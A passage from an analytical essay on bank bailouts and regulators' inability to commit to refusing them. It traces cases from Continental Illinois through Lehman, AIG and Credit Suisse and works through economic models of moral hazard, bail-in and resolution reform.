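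Seafirst was in danger within months. It had nearly $10 billion in assets and held 37% of Washington State's banking assets, so no other bank in the state could easily absorb it, and state law barred out-of-state banks from buying it. The FDIC prepared a $250 million loan, and Seafirst's chief executive signed undated papers so that the money could go out immediately. The state legislature then changed the law in an emergency session, and Bank of America bought Seafirst in 1983.

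Refusing a bailout did much less harm when the failing bank had a buyer, just as rejecting a school levy did less harm to Oregon's voters when they were guaranteed a minimum budget. Nurisso and Prescott think that Commonwealth, First Pennsylvania and Continental might also have found buyers if state laws had allowed it. Part of the harm from refusing therefore came from banking laws that legislatures could have changed before the crises.

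Congress had meanwhile rewritten the essentiality rule. Under the 1982 Garn–St Germain Act, the FDIC could help any failing bank without finding it essential, as long as the help cost no more than liquidation. A finding that the bank was essential, originally a condition for rescuing it, now let the FDIC spend more than that. According to the House staff report, Congress was mainly thinking of struggling savings institutions, and nobody seems to have considered a rescue of one of the ten largest banks.

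### Continental Illinois

Continental had about $41 billion in assets. It had grown quickly by lending to companies, but Illinois law prevented it from opening branches to attract ordinary depositors, so it relied on short-term borrowing in the money markets. After Penn Square failed, two years before Continental's own rescue, regulators urged Continental's directors to change its management and lending policy. Isaac recalled in the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* that the directors replied that this would finish the bank and that the regulators would be blamed. The regulators did not insist, because Continental was already too important for them to risk a confrontation.

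In May 1984, rumors of bankruptcy started a run on Continental, which lost about $9 billion in funding. Isaac told Congress that closing the bank would have tied up more than $30 billion of uninsured claims for years. Paying the insured depositors of such a large bank would also have taken the FDIC a month or more. The authorities put together two packages.

| Date in 1984 | Source of help | What it provided |
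|---|---|---|
| May 17 | FDIC | $1.5 billion in temporary capital, and a promise that no depositor or general creditor would lose money |
| May 17 | Other banks | $500 million in temporary capital and more than $5.3 billion in credit |
| May 17 | Federal Reserve | Any further cash that Continental needed |
| July 26 | FDIC | $1 billion in new capital, in return for the right to own 80% of the parent company |
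| July 26 | FDIC | Purchase of bad loans with a face value of more than $5.1 billion for $3.5 billion, by taking over that amount of Continental's debt to the Federal Reserve |

Deposit insurance was legally limited to $100,000 per depositor, which covered only a little over $3 billion of Continental's deposits. The FDIC promised to cover everything else as well. Shareholders lost most of their stake and later the rest, and the top managers lost their jobs. The R Street Institute, a think tank, therefore describes the rescue as a bailout of the bank's creditors. The FDIC eventually put its loss at about $1.1 billion.

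The FDIC's lawyers defined Continental's community as "the trade area it serves, plus the regional and national banking community". The House staff doubted that Congress had meant a community that could include the whole world. Sprague recalled that "it was clear that we could do whatever we wanted" after the long deliberations over Unity.

The rescue also ended an attempt to make large depositors more careful. In 13 failures in 1983 and 1984, the FDIC had tried what it called a modified payoff. It paid insured depositors in full and immediately gave uninsured depositors part of their money, based on what it expected to recover from the bank's assets, so they still bore some of the loss. Isaac told Congress that the FDIC could not yet manage this at a bank of Continental's size, and that it had promised not to change its policy abruptly. But large depositors could see that the FDIC had imposed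 losses at small banks and stopped when a very large one got into trouble.

At a congressional hearing that September, the Comptroller, C. T. Conover, discussed the country's 11 largest banks and admitted that "we don't have a way right now" to handle the failure of one, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* (2023). Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was now a new kind of bank, called "too big to fail". Federal Reserve History credits the episode with bringing the phrase into common use.

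The House staff worried about moral hazard, where banks take more risk because they expect someone else to bear the losses. They also expected large depositors to prefer the biggest banks, which could then borrow more cheaply than their smaller competitors. Other banks soon pressed for the same protection. Between 1985 and 1990, more than 99% of uninsured deposits at failed institutions were fully protected, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Alarming Costs of Preventing Bank Runs*.

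### Did weak commitment lower the threshold?

Nurisso and Prescott argue that regulators rescue banks they ought to let fail because they cannot commit in advance. Suppose a rescue costs the public $1 billion directly, and the expectation of rescues leads banks to take risks that cost another $2 billion. A regulator who could commit in advance would rescue only a bank whose failure would cost more than $3 billion. During a crisis, the regulator cannot undo the risks banks have already taken, so unless it worries about its reputation, it will rescue any bank whose failure would cost more than $1 billion.

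Their main evidence is the size of the banks. The figures below come from *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail*, a shorter Cleveland Fed article by the same economists.

| Bank | Assets in the year before, $ billion | Share of US GDP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth, 1972 | 1.3 | 0.11% | Bailout |
| Franklin National, 1974 | 5.0 | 0.34% | Federal Reserve loans, then sale |
| First Pennsylvania, 1980 | 8.4 | 0.31% | Bailout |
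| Penn Square, 1982 | 0.5 | 0.02% | Payoff |
| Seafirst, 1983 | 9.8 | 0.29% | Sale, with a bailout ready |
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 40.7 | 1.07% | Bailout |

Adjusted for the growth of the banking industry, Commonwealth would have been only the 53rd largest U.S. commercial bank in 2016, and First Pennsylvania the 32nd. Nurisso and Prescott find it hard to believe that either failure would have been too much for financial markets to absorb.

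This is plausible, but it depends on their judgment of what would have happened. The Commonwealth rescue also has other explanations. Sprague wrote that nobody wanted to face the biggest bank failure in history, "particularly the Fed". Officials who want to keep a disaster off their own record may rescue too many banks even if they could commit to refusing. In a 1988 interview, Carter Golembe blamed politics, since Michigan was an important state in the 1972 presidential election.

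The fear of panic was easier to defend in Continental's case, although the regulators' estimate of the damage was flawed. FDIC staff found that 2,299 banks had money in Continental. Of these, 66 had more than their entire capital there, and another 113 had between half and all of theirs. Conover told Congress that the 66 would certainly have failed, along with many of the others. But the staff had ignored deposit insurance and whatever the banks would have recovered. If liquidation had returned 90% of the money, a bank whose money in Continental equaled its capital would have lost a tenth of that capital, though it might have waited years for the other 90%.

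Isaac refused to endorse Conover's estimate but still expected some small banks to fail. When the committee chairman asked for the FDIC's written analyses, Isaac said there were none and that the business relied on "educated guesses". Regulators therefore decided to rescue Continental using rough figures that nobody had time to improve.

Regulators worried even more about other large banks. A week after the first package, rumors of funding trouble at Manufacturers Hanover, a big New York bank, cut its share price by 11% in a day. Yet according to Federal Reserve History, studies of bank share prices have found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors expected Continental's troubles to spread. But investors who expected a rescue had less reason to sell shares in other banks, so calm prices would not prove that a failure would have been safe. Penn Square's closure hurt Seafirst and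 Continental mostly because they had bought its bad loans.

It is also unclear how firmly lenders believed in a rescue, since they would have had little reason to run if they had been certain of one. *Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?* (Carlson and Rose, 2016) found that the run slowed but did not stop after the government guaranteed all of Continental's liabilities. Continental's borrowing from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the supporting banks fell from $9.4 billion in mid-May to $8.2 billion in mid-June, then rose to $12.6 billion by late July. Isaac blamed press speculation and uncertainty about the permanent plan. Even an explicit guarantee did not fully reassure lenders, so the earlier rescues can hardly have done so.

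The argument that weak commitment lowered the size threshold for rescues is therefore more convincing for Commonwealth and First Pennsylvania than for Continental. Nurisso and Prescott themselves doubt that regulators would have let Continental fail in 1984 even if they had closed Commonwealth in 1972. They think that closing Commonwealth would have raised that threshold and made First Pennsylvania's lenders less willing to fund its bet on interest rates.

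### The 1991 law

Congress abolished the essentiality rule in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. The FDIC now had to handle each bank failure in the way that cost its insurance fund least, and it could not protect uninsured depositors if doing so increased the fund's loss. But the law included a new escape clause, the systemic-risk exception, for failures that threatened the financial system.

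Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors must support using the exception, and the treasury secretary must then approve it after consulting the president. Congress's auditors review the decision afterward, and the banking industry has to repay the extra cost through a special charge. Under the old rule, fewer officials had to answer for a rescue, because the FDIC's own board could approve one by reinterpreting a single word.

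Uninsured depositors began to lose money more often. According to the FDIC, they went unprotected in 19% of bank failures and assisted rescues from 1986 through 1991, and in 62% from 1992 through 1994. But no very large bank failed in those later years, so the figures do not show whether regulators would have refused to rescue one.

Nurisso and Prescott doubt that the 1991 law would have prevented many of the earlier rescues. In every case they studied except Unity and Farmers', regulators had cited systemic risk, so regulators could have given much the same reasons under the new exception. Regulators first used the exception in the fall of 2008 and used it again in 2023.

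## Lehman Brothers and AIG, September 2008

The 1991 law applied to banks with insured deposits. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank that depended on short-term borrowing in the markets, so when it ran out of cash in September 2008, only the Federal Reserve (the Fed) could lend it enough to survive. The Fed refused, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company that had been asking for help for a week.

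Laurence Ball's *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) reconstructs what happened from official investigations, Fed records and participants' memoirs.

| Date in 2008 | What happened | Fed lending |
|---|---|---|
| March 16 | JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear Stearns, another investment bank | $30 billion against Bear's hard-to-sell assets |
| September 15 | Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy | None to the parent |
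| September 15–18 | Lehman's New York brokerage stayed open until Barclays bought part of it | $20–28 billion |
| September 16 | AIG avoided bankruptcy and gave up about 80% of its shares | Up to $85 billion |
| From October | Companies could no longer easily sell short-term debt, so the Fed financed purchases of it | $335 billion of debt held at the end of the year |

Politicians of both parties had attacked the Bear Stearns rescue. When Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson looked for a buyer for Lehman, Bank of America and Barclays both cited that rescue and said they might take over the firm if the Fed financed some of Lehman's assets. Paulson refused. On September 11 he told Fed officials that he could not be "Mr. Bailout", and the next evening he told the heads of the big Wall Street firms that there would be no public money.

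By Saturday, September 13, Barclays had tentatively agreed to buy Lehman, and the other firms were going to lend $40 billion against the assets Barclays did not want. On Sunday the British regulator refused to let Barclays guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two. Lehman could not pay its bills on Monday morning without a loan, and Fed officials told its executives to file for bankruptcy.

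Stock prices fell sharply on Monday, and the cost of insuring the debts of the remaining investment banks jumped. Even General Electric had trouble selling its short-term debt. But officials took some time to see how bad the damage was. At a Fed meeting on Tuesday morning, three regional Fed presidents praised the decision to let Lehman fail. One of them, Thomas Hoenig, said the market had been "beginning to play the Treasury and us". Only Eric Rosengren of Boston thought it was too soon to judge.

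Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, told a group of bankers on Monday evening that there was no government money for AIG. He changed his mind after a conference call at three in the morning and then persuaded Paulson. Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, later estimated that there would have been an 80% chance of a second depression if AIG had failed.

### Whether the Fed could have lent to Lehman

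The Fed could lend to companies other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it. Bernanke has said since October 2008 that Lehman did not have enough collateral, and that the Fed could have saved it only by breaking the law.

Ball disagrees. Valued realistically, Lehman's assets were worth about $570 billion. Its debts were about the same, but $115 billion of them were not due for at least a year. Even if every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have needed to borrow $455 billion and could have pledged all $570 billion of its assets as collateral. The assets would have covered that loan unless they lost more than a fifth of their value. Ball thinks Lehman needed only about $88 billion to keep going for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that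 the Fed already accepted as collateral under its lending program for investment banks.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. Ball calls the $88 billion estimate speculative. After other firms' corrections to its real estate values, Lehman's assets were worth between $2 billion less and $13 billion more than its debts. Nobody knew in September 2008 how far prices would fall. Geithner told Bernanke that a loan would only feed "an unstoppable run".

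The evidence about the officials' motives is stronger. Fed staff had spent months studying ways to lend to Lehman, but Ball (2018), in *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*, found almost no discussion of collateral or legal authority before the bankruptcy. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. He later said he regretted that testimony. The commission that investigated the crisis asked him how large Lehman's collateral shortfall had been in dollars, and he did not answer. The New York Fed's top lawyer testified that officials had never seriously considered a loan to Lehman's parent company.

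The AIG loan also makes the legal explanation harder to accept. AIG's collateral was mainly shares in its own insurance companies, which had no market price. A New York Fed memo written two days before the loan warned that these companies might not have enough assets to cover AIG's needs. Geithner later testified that there had been a "substantial risk" of losing billions of dollars. Worries about the law therefore probably did not decide Lehman's fate, even if a loan to Lehman would have been riskier than Ball believes.

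### What the refusal says about commitment

If Bernanke is right, the Fed had no legal choice, and a commitment device is supposed to remove choice. But it prevents risky behavior only if people know about it beforehand. The Fed had lent to rescue Bear Stearns under the same law six months earlier, and nobody had announced that Lehman would not qualify, so the law gave Lehman's lenders no reason to be more careful. On this account, the public suffered the full harm of refusal and got little of the benefit that a binding rule can bring. The rule also prevented rescues only briefly, since the Fed found AIG's collateral satisfactory the next day.

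If Ball is right, officials could have rescued Lehman and chose not to. He gives two likely reasons: Paulson feared the political reaction to another rescue, and officials hoped that the markets had prepared for Lehman's failure. In terms of the approval example, the fear made approval look worse to Paulson, and the hope made refusal look better than it was. Neither reason committed officials to refusing, and they stopped once they had seen a day of panic and studied what AIG's failure might do.

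The threat had some effect over the weekend. After Paulson ruled out public money, the Wall Street firms agreed to put up $40 billion of their own. Paulson later wrote that he would have accepted a rescue like Bear Stearns's if a buyer had needed it, so he may have been partly bluffing. But the threat came too late to prevent Lehman's bad investments, which it had made long before September.

Refusing to rescue Lehman also showed the public how much harm a refusal could do. This made later rescues easier to defend, rather than strengthening the government's reputation for refusing. Bernanke wrote that Congress would never have approved that fall's large rescue program if no big firm had failed.

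### Banks that gain by failing together

Officials also found fewer private buyers as 2008 went on. JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns in March, and Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch on the weekend that Lehman failed. When AIG needed $75 billion, a group of banks led by JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs decided not to lend it. New York Fed officials said the banks wanted to conserve their capital after Lehman's failure, though some banks said AIG did not have enough collateral.

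*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows how a shortage of buyers can affect what banks do before a crisis. The model has two banks, which can lend to the same industry or to different ones. If one bank fails, the other buys it. If both fail, the only buyers left are outsiders, who run banks less well, so the government may prefer to rescue both.

Suppose each bank is worth $100 million to its owners or to another bank, but only $60 million to outsiders. Each bank owes $100 million to insured depositors, and every dollar the government raises in taxes does 20 cents of extra harm. Selling a failed bank to outsiders wastes $40 million of its value. If the government rescues the bank instead, it gives up the $60 million sale price and must raise that amount in taxes, which does $12 million of extra harm. So if both banks fail, the government rescues them.

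Now suppose each bank has a 20% chance of failing. Their failures are independent if they lend to different industries, but if they lend to the same industry, either both fail or neither does. A bank that fails alone is worth nothing to its owners, while a bank that survives alone can buy the other for $60 million and gain $40 million.

| | Different industries | Same industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both banks fail | 4% | 20% |
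| Owners' expected gain from a rescue | $4 million | $20 million |
| Owners' expected gain from buying the other bank | $6.4 million | 0 |
| Total | $10.4 million | $20 million |

The owners do better if both banks lend to the same industry, although this makes it five times as likely that both will fail. The government could remove this advantage by taking more than 60% of any bank it rescues. But in the model, owners with too small a share run their bank badly, so the government may not be able to take that much.

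The government could instead commit to selling both banks to outsiders. On these numbers, its expected loss would be $6.4 million, compared with $8 million if everyone expects a rescue. But if each bank has a 40% chance of failing, the commitment raises the expected loss from $16 million to $19.2 million, because both banks often fail by coincidence and the government has to waste their value each time. The commitment is worthwhile only if each bank's chance of failure is below 30%. As in the approval example, a rigid promise does more harm than good when honest failures are frequent.

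Acharya and Yorulmazer also find that small banks have more reason to imitate large ones than the reverse. A large bank can profit by surviving and buying a small one, but a small bank cannot afford to buy a large one. They cite evidence that American regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of the early 1980s. However, the regional banks may have had other reasons, such as that managers are less likely to be blamed for losing money when everyone else does too.

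### When one bank's risks encourage the others

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, describe another reason for banks to take the same risks, one that does not depend on who can buy a failed bank. Governments often help banks with broad measures such as very low interest rates. These measures do harm elsewhere, such as by making bad projects cheap to finance, and much of this harm is the same whether three banks need help or thirty. So a government will accept the harm only if enough banks are in trouble.

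Suppose there are ten equal banks, and each failure would cost the public $12 billion. A general rescue costs $55 billion, plus $2 billion for each bank it saves. If five banks are in danger, letting them fail costs $60 billion and rescuing them costs $65 billion, so the government lets them fail. If six are in danger, letting them fail costs $72 billion and rescuing them costs $67 billion, so the government rescues them.

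Each bank can finance itself safely or rely on short-term loans, which are more profitable but leave it in danger if a crisis comes. A bank that expects at most four others to take the risk should play safe, because nobody will rescue it. If it expects at least five others to do so, it should join them, since that will bring the number to six or more, enough for a rescue. The ten banks may therefore all play safe or all take the risk, depending on what they expect of each other. Farhi and Tirole conclude that it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles".

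Breaking up the banks does not help in this model. If each of the ten splits into two equal halves that take the same risks, the government will rescue them once twelve of the twenty are in danger, the same share as before. Making banks hold enough cash to get through a crisis does help. If such a rule is too costly to apply to every bank, Farhi and Tirole would apply it to those the government would be most tempted to rescue. The same reasoning could apply to public agencies if many of them relied on one AI model.

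*Time-Consistent Bailout Plans* (Pastén, 2011) compares this model to Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, where the government's promise not to build dams fails only if people expect it to fail. Pastén finds that a government that cares about its reputation can rule out the largest rescues but may not be patient enough to rule out smaller ones.

Banks took similar risks before 2008. According to Farhi and Tirole, ABN Amro had promised to support off-balance-sheet companies whose short-term debt in January 2007 was about twice the bank's own equity. Such figures fit their model but do not show that the banks were counting on a rescue, since some may have underestimated the danger. In that case, under their model, more sophisticated banks would take the same risks because the others' mistakes had made a general rescue more likely.

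### Limiting debt and size beforehand

Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, ask how a government that cannot bind itself could make rescues less tempting. In their model, managers work harder when their firm might go bankrupt, because they would lose their jobs if it did. But bankruptcy also wastes resources, since the new managers know the firm less well. Once a firm is in trouble, a well-meaning government pays off some of the firm's debts to avoid this waste. Managers expect this, so they work less hard.

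Suppose a firm in trouble is equally likely to turn out to be worth $50, $60, $70, $80 or $90 million. It goes bankrupt if it is worth less than it owes, and bankruptcy destroys a fifth of its value. A rescue would cost society $6 million in the future, because managers elsewhere would make less effort.

If the firm owes $85 million, it goes bankrupt in four of the five cases, with an average loss of $10.4 million, and the government prefers to rescue it. If a rule limits its debt to $65 million, it goes bankrupt in only two cases, with an average loss of $4.4 million, and the government lets it fail. The debt limit makes the refusal credible without any promise, because refusing now costs less than a rescue.

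Size matters for the same reason. A firm twice as large with the same ratio of debt to value would lose $8.8 million on average, and the government would again be tempted to rescue it if a rescue still cost $6 million. In the 2016 published version, Chari and Kehoe conclude that governments should regulate debt and tax size. No firm has a reason to limit its debt and size voluntarily, because it bears only a small part of the harm when its borrowing makes rescues more likely.

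These limits leave society better off than it would be without them, but worse off than if the government could commit never to rescue anyone. The government also has to set and enforce the limits in good times, when firms will press for looser ones.

Chari and Kehoe proposed a cap on the size of banks in an earlier version of their paper. Pastén objects that a cap would achieve little if banks could set up new banks that took the same risks, and Farhi and Tirole's example supports this objection. A size limit is more useful when a single large firm can create the emergency, as Continental Illinois nearly did in 1984. Debt limits and cash requirements help in both situations because they reduce the harm from each failure or the number of firms that need help.

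### Leaving rescues uncertain

"Constructive ambiguity" is the policy of not saying which banks the government would rescue. It is meant to make banks careful, because they can't count on help, while leaving the government free to act in an emergency.

The approval example suggests a limit to this, because the proposer there sent a good plan only if it put the chance of refusal above 5/8. At that threshold, a vague policy would not change the behavior of a bank that it left thinking refusal and rescue were equally likely. Vagueness about a very large bank may also create little doubt, because its lenders can work out how much harm its failure would do.

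Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, offer a better reason to think that uncertainty can help. In their model, the government is uncertain rather than deliberately vague. When the first bank gets into trouble, the government does not know whether the problem is limited to that bank or will soon affect all of them. If only one bank is in trouble, a healthy bank can buy it and no rescue is needed.

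Suppose a rescue costs $10 billion, and letting the first bank fail costs $30 billion if the crisis is general and nothing otherwise. The government should wait if it thinks the chance of a general crisis is below one in three. The first bank to fail then gets no help, though later ones may. Each bank therefore tries to be a little safer than the others, and this competition can eliminate the excessive risk.

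Nosal and Ordoñez give Lehman as an example of a government waiting to learn more, and Fed officials' statements on September 16 support this. The officials were unsure how serious the situation was, and they rescued AIG once they had learned more. But Bear Stearns was the first investment bank to get into trouble in 2008, and the Fed rescued it. A bank looking at that case would not have concluded that getting into trouble first was dangerous.

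The model also works less well if one bank is much larger than the others. Nobody can buy it, so the government rescues it even if it fails first. Smaller banks can then take almost as much risk as the large one without failing first.

Critics of ambiguity worry more about what happens once a crisis has begun. Nosal and Ordoñez cite work by Cukierman and Izhakian, who showed in 2011 that uncertainty about what policymakers will do can cause a sudden collapse if investors prepare for the worst case. After the government rescued Bear Stearns, refused Lehman and rescued AIG within six months, a lender to Morgan Stanley could not easily tell whether the government would rescue that bank too. Such a lender may withdraw its money rather than wait to find out. Ambiguity may thus make banks somewhat more careful before a crisis, but also make their lenders more likely to run during one.

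### When refusing is the mistake

Some economists think a government should plan to rescue banks in certain crises. Nosal and Ordoñez mention work by Green and by Keister, who argue that banks would hold too much idle cash if they had no prospect of help. Suppose ten banks would each need $10 billion in a crisis that has a 5% chance of happening each year. If they keep the whole $100 billion in cash and lose 2% a year in income on it, that costs them $2 billion every year. If the government instead raises the money when it is needed, and each dollar does 20 cents of harm through taxes, the average cost is $1 billion a year. The rescue is cheaper, provided expecting it does not make crises much more likely.

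Chari and Kehoe note that in Keister's model, too, banks that expect help keep too little cash, so the government needs regulation as well as rescues. Bianchi, whose work Nosal and Ordoñez discuss, finds that rescues encourage much less risk-taking if the government gives them only in a general crisis. This is an escape clause, and it works best if banks cannot cause the crisis themselves. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, banks can cause one by all lending to the same industry.

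A strict ban on rescues could also turn one failure into a panic. Lenders who know that no help will come have good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, even from a bank whose assets are worth more than its debts. Many of Lehman's short-term lenders refused to renew their loans, even though they held collateral worth more than the loans. After the bankruptcy, the damage spread to companies that had never asked for government help.

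Ball thinks that refusing Lehman was a mistake of this kind. A Fed loan would have left several outcomes open besides the bailout or bankruptcy that newspapers described. Barclays could have held its shareholder vote. Lehman could have sold its real estate and carried on as a smaller firm, or closed down gradually. Its executives had started to plan a closure over six months but dropped the idea when they learned that the Fed would not lend. Ball admits that nobody can know how these alternatives would have turned out, but believes they would probably have done less harm than a sudden bankruptcy.

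A slower closure would also have made refusal less damaging, because the Fed could have stopped lending later, when fewer other firms depended on Lehman. But lenders might have used those six months to get their money out at the Fed's expense, and lenders to the next troubled firm might have expected the same chance. To prevent that, the authorities would have needed a way to make Lehman's creditors take losses while its business kept running, something governments tried to create after 2008.

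## Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

In November 2011 the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, endorsed a common standard for dealing with banks thought too big to fail. The standard comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central bankers, regulators and finance officials. It calls for resolution, in which officials take over a failing bank and make its shareholders and creditors bear the losses while the bank keeps serving its customers.

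The 1991 American law had already directed officials not to protect large creditors. The reforms after 2008 repeated that promise in many countries but also tried to reduce the harm of keeping it. In the approval example, a reform that cut the cost of refusal from 30 to 15 would bring it below the threshold of 20, making refusal credible without a promise.

Regulators made banks raise more capital, which is shareholders' money and takes losses first. A 2015 FSB standard added a second layer of protection for the largest banks, mostly bonds whose holders lose money before depositors do. Governments also gave regulators the power of bail-in, which lets them cancel such bonds or turn them into shares without anyone's consent. Large banks and their regulators now also prepare resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how a bank would keep its staff, computer systems and access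 to payment networks while its parent company failed.

### A bail-in with numbers

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets. It owes $80 billion to depositors and other ordinary creditors and $12 billion to holders of bail-in bonds, so the remaining $8 billion belongs to its shareholders. It then loses $10 billion on bad loans.

| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
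|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits and other ordinary debts | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bail-in bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Shareholders' equity | 8 | −2 | 10 |

The regulator cancels the old shares and gives the bondholders new ones in place of their bonds. The bondholders had claims of $12 billion and now own a bank with $10 billion of equity, so they lose $2 billion if their shares are worth $10 billion. The old shareholders lose all $8 billion. Depositors lose nothing and can use their accounts on Monday. To rescue the bank and leave it equally strong, a government would have had to put in $12 billion, and the bondholders would have lost nothing.

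Although the bank is only $2 billion short, ordinary bankruptcy would do far more damage because it could tie up most of the $92 billion of claims for years, as Isaac feared would happen at Continental Illinois.

In this example, a bail-in can absorb at most $20 billion of losses, and it brings in no cash. If depositors withdraw $15 billion on Monday, the bank must quickly borrow or sell assets, so the central bank may still have to lend to it. If other banks hold many of the bonds, a bail-in also passes some of the losses on to them.

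### What lenders expected

A bank's borrowing costs give some idea of whether its lenders expect a rescue. The Stanford economist Darrell Duffie argued in a Hoover Institution working paper that lenders charged the biggest financial firms very little before 2008 because they assumed the government would not let them fail. Duffie thought lenders were right to expect enormous damage from a failure, since nobody had yet developed a safe way to handle one. If the reforms after 2008 were credible, lenders should have started charging more for the same risk.

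Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, tested this for American banks whose failure regulators think could damage the world's financial system. In an earlier presentation (2019), they noted that insuring the debts of five big American banks and five European ones against default cost much more after the crisis than before it. This was puzzling because the banks had more capital after the crisis, which should have made the insurance cheaper.

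The economists used data from 2001 to 2022 and found that, after adjusting for each bank's risk of insolvency, the American banks paid roughly 170% more to borrow from professional investors than before the crisis. The estimated chance that the government would not bail out an insolvent bank had more than doubled, according to a summary by ANU, the Australian university where Berndt and Zhu work.

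A hypothetical example shows how these two results can both be true. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of becoming insolvent each year, and its lenders lose 60% of their money if nobody rescues it. If lenders think the chance of no rescue is 25%, they expect to lose an average of 0.15% a year and will charge about that much extra interest. If they raise their estimate to 67.5%, the extra interest rises to about 0.41%, an increase of 170%, even though the bank is no more likely to become insolvent.

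The result depends on measuring the risk of insolvency correctly. If lenders underestimated this risk before 2008 and later corrected their estimates, borrowing costs would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind about rescues. A doubling is also little evidence that the threat was strong enough. An increase from 20% to 45%, for example, would still fall short of the 5/8 needed in the approval example.

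The FSB (2021) reached a similar conclusion when it evaluated the reforms. It found that indicators of moral hazard had improved and took this as a sign that investors believed in the reforms. The FSB also acknowledged gaps, but it was judging a program it had helped design.

Hellwig (2021) was less impressed in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis: Too-big-to-fail is still with us*, arguing that the FSB had taken too narrow a view of what shareholders' equity does. For example, a bank with plenty of equity does not have to cut back so sharply after a loss, which limits the damage to everyone else. The American Action Forum, a think tank, concluded that American reforms had reduced the expectation of rescues without eliminating it, and warned that every attempt to measure the value of that expectation has possible weaknesses.

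### The plan for Credit Suisse

In the spring of 2023, Credit Suisse and three American regional banks collapsed. Together they had more than $1 trillion in assets, according to the BIS's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026). Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, was the first globally important bank to reach the point of failure under the new rules. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had given it full marks for its resolution planning only months earlier, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

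The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes two runs on Credit Suisse. The first came in early October 2022, after years of trouble at the bank and as rumors spread on social media. Clients withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day, but Credit Suisse had CHF 230 billion of cash and easily sold assets and got through without help from the central bank. The second run began on March 15, 2023, in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. The Swiss National Bank made CHF 50 billion available, but the run continued. By Sunday, March 19, FINMA considered the bank unable to survive, although its capital was still above the legal minimum.

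FINMA had started preparing for this in the summer of 2022. It valued the bank twice, worked through legal problems with American and British authorities, and sent them nearly final documents on Saturday, March 18. The plan had these parts:

- Shareholders would lose everything, and so would holders of "additional tier 1" (AT1) bonds, a risky type of bond meant to take losses before other bonds do.
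- All the bail-in bonds would become new shares.
- FINMA would appoint new managers.
- The central bank would lend up to CHF 100 billion, guaranteed by the state.

Under the plan, Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with common equity tier 1 (CET1), the strongest form of bank capital, equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. That is several times what regulators normally require. Foreign regulators told the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that they had been ready to support the plan.

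On Sunday evening the Swiss authorities instead announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse. The government had issued an emergency decree suspending the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the takeover. The lack of a shareholder vote had stopped Barclays from rescuing Lehman in 2008.

| Who | Sale to UBS | Prepared bail-in |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion | Would have received nothing |
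| AT1 bondholders | Lost about CHF 16 billion in face value | Would have lost the same |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Lost nothing | Would have received shares in place of their bonds |
| Central bank | Offered up to CHF 200 billion in new loans | Would have offered up to CHF 100 billion under a state guarantee |
| Swiss state | Guaranteed half of those loans, and up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses after the first CHF 5 billion | Would have guaranteed the loans |

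Shareholders' stock was worth about CHF 7.4 billion at Friday's closing price, so they lost more than half of what remained of their investment. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but here they kept CHF 3 billion while the AT1 bondholders got nothing.

### Why the authorities preferred a sale

FINMA (2023) explained that the authorities considered the takeover the fastest way to stabilize the situation, and less risky than a restructuring. More capital would not necessarily have stopped the run, since clients were leaving a bank that already met its capital requirements. A takeover by UBS gave clients a simpler reason to stay, because officials did not have to persuade them on Monday morning that Credit Suisse could survive on its own.

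The Swiss authorities also feared that a bail-in would harm other banks. It would have converted more than CHF 50 billion of bonds and similar instruments into capital just after several American banks had failed. American securities law was a further difficulty. Many of the bondholders were American, and the conversion would have counted as a sale of new shares to them. Such a sale must be registered or exempt, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion.

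BusinessLive (2023) reported that finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said there had been little choice and did not want Switzerland to experiment as the first country to close a global bank. This suggests why a procedure that looks acceptable on paper may still go unused. Suppose a reviewer expects refusal to cause a loss of 5 if all goes well, but sees a 10% chance that it will set off a crisis with a loss of 200. The expected loss is 24.5, which is above the 20 at which approval becomes the better choice, and even an 8% chance of a crisis would put it above 20.

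Nobody had tried a bail-in on a bank like Credit Suisse, so officials could not rule out a disaster. A successful bail-in would have reduced these doubts for every country with a large bank, but Switzerland would have borne much of the risk. Each government therefore had reason to hope that another would go first.

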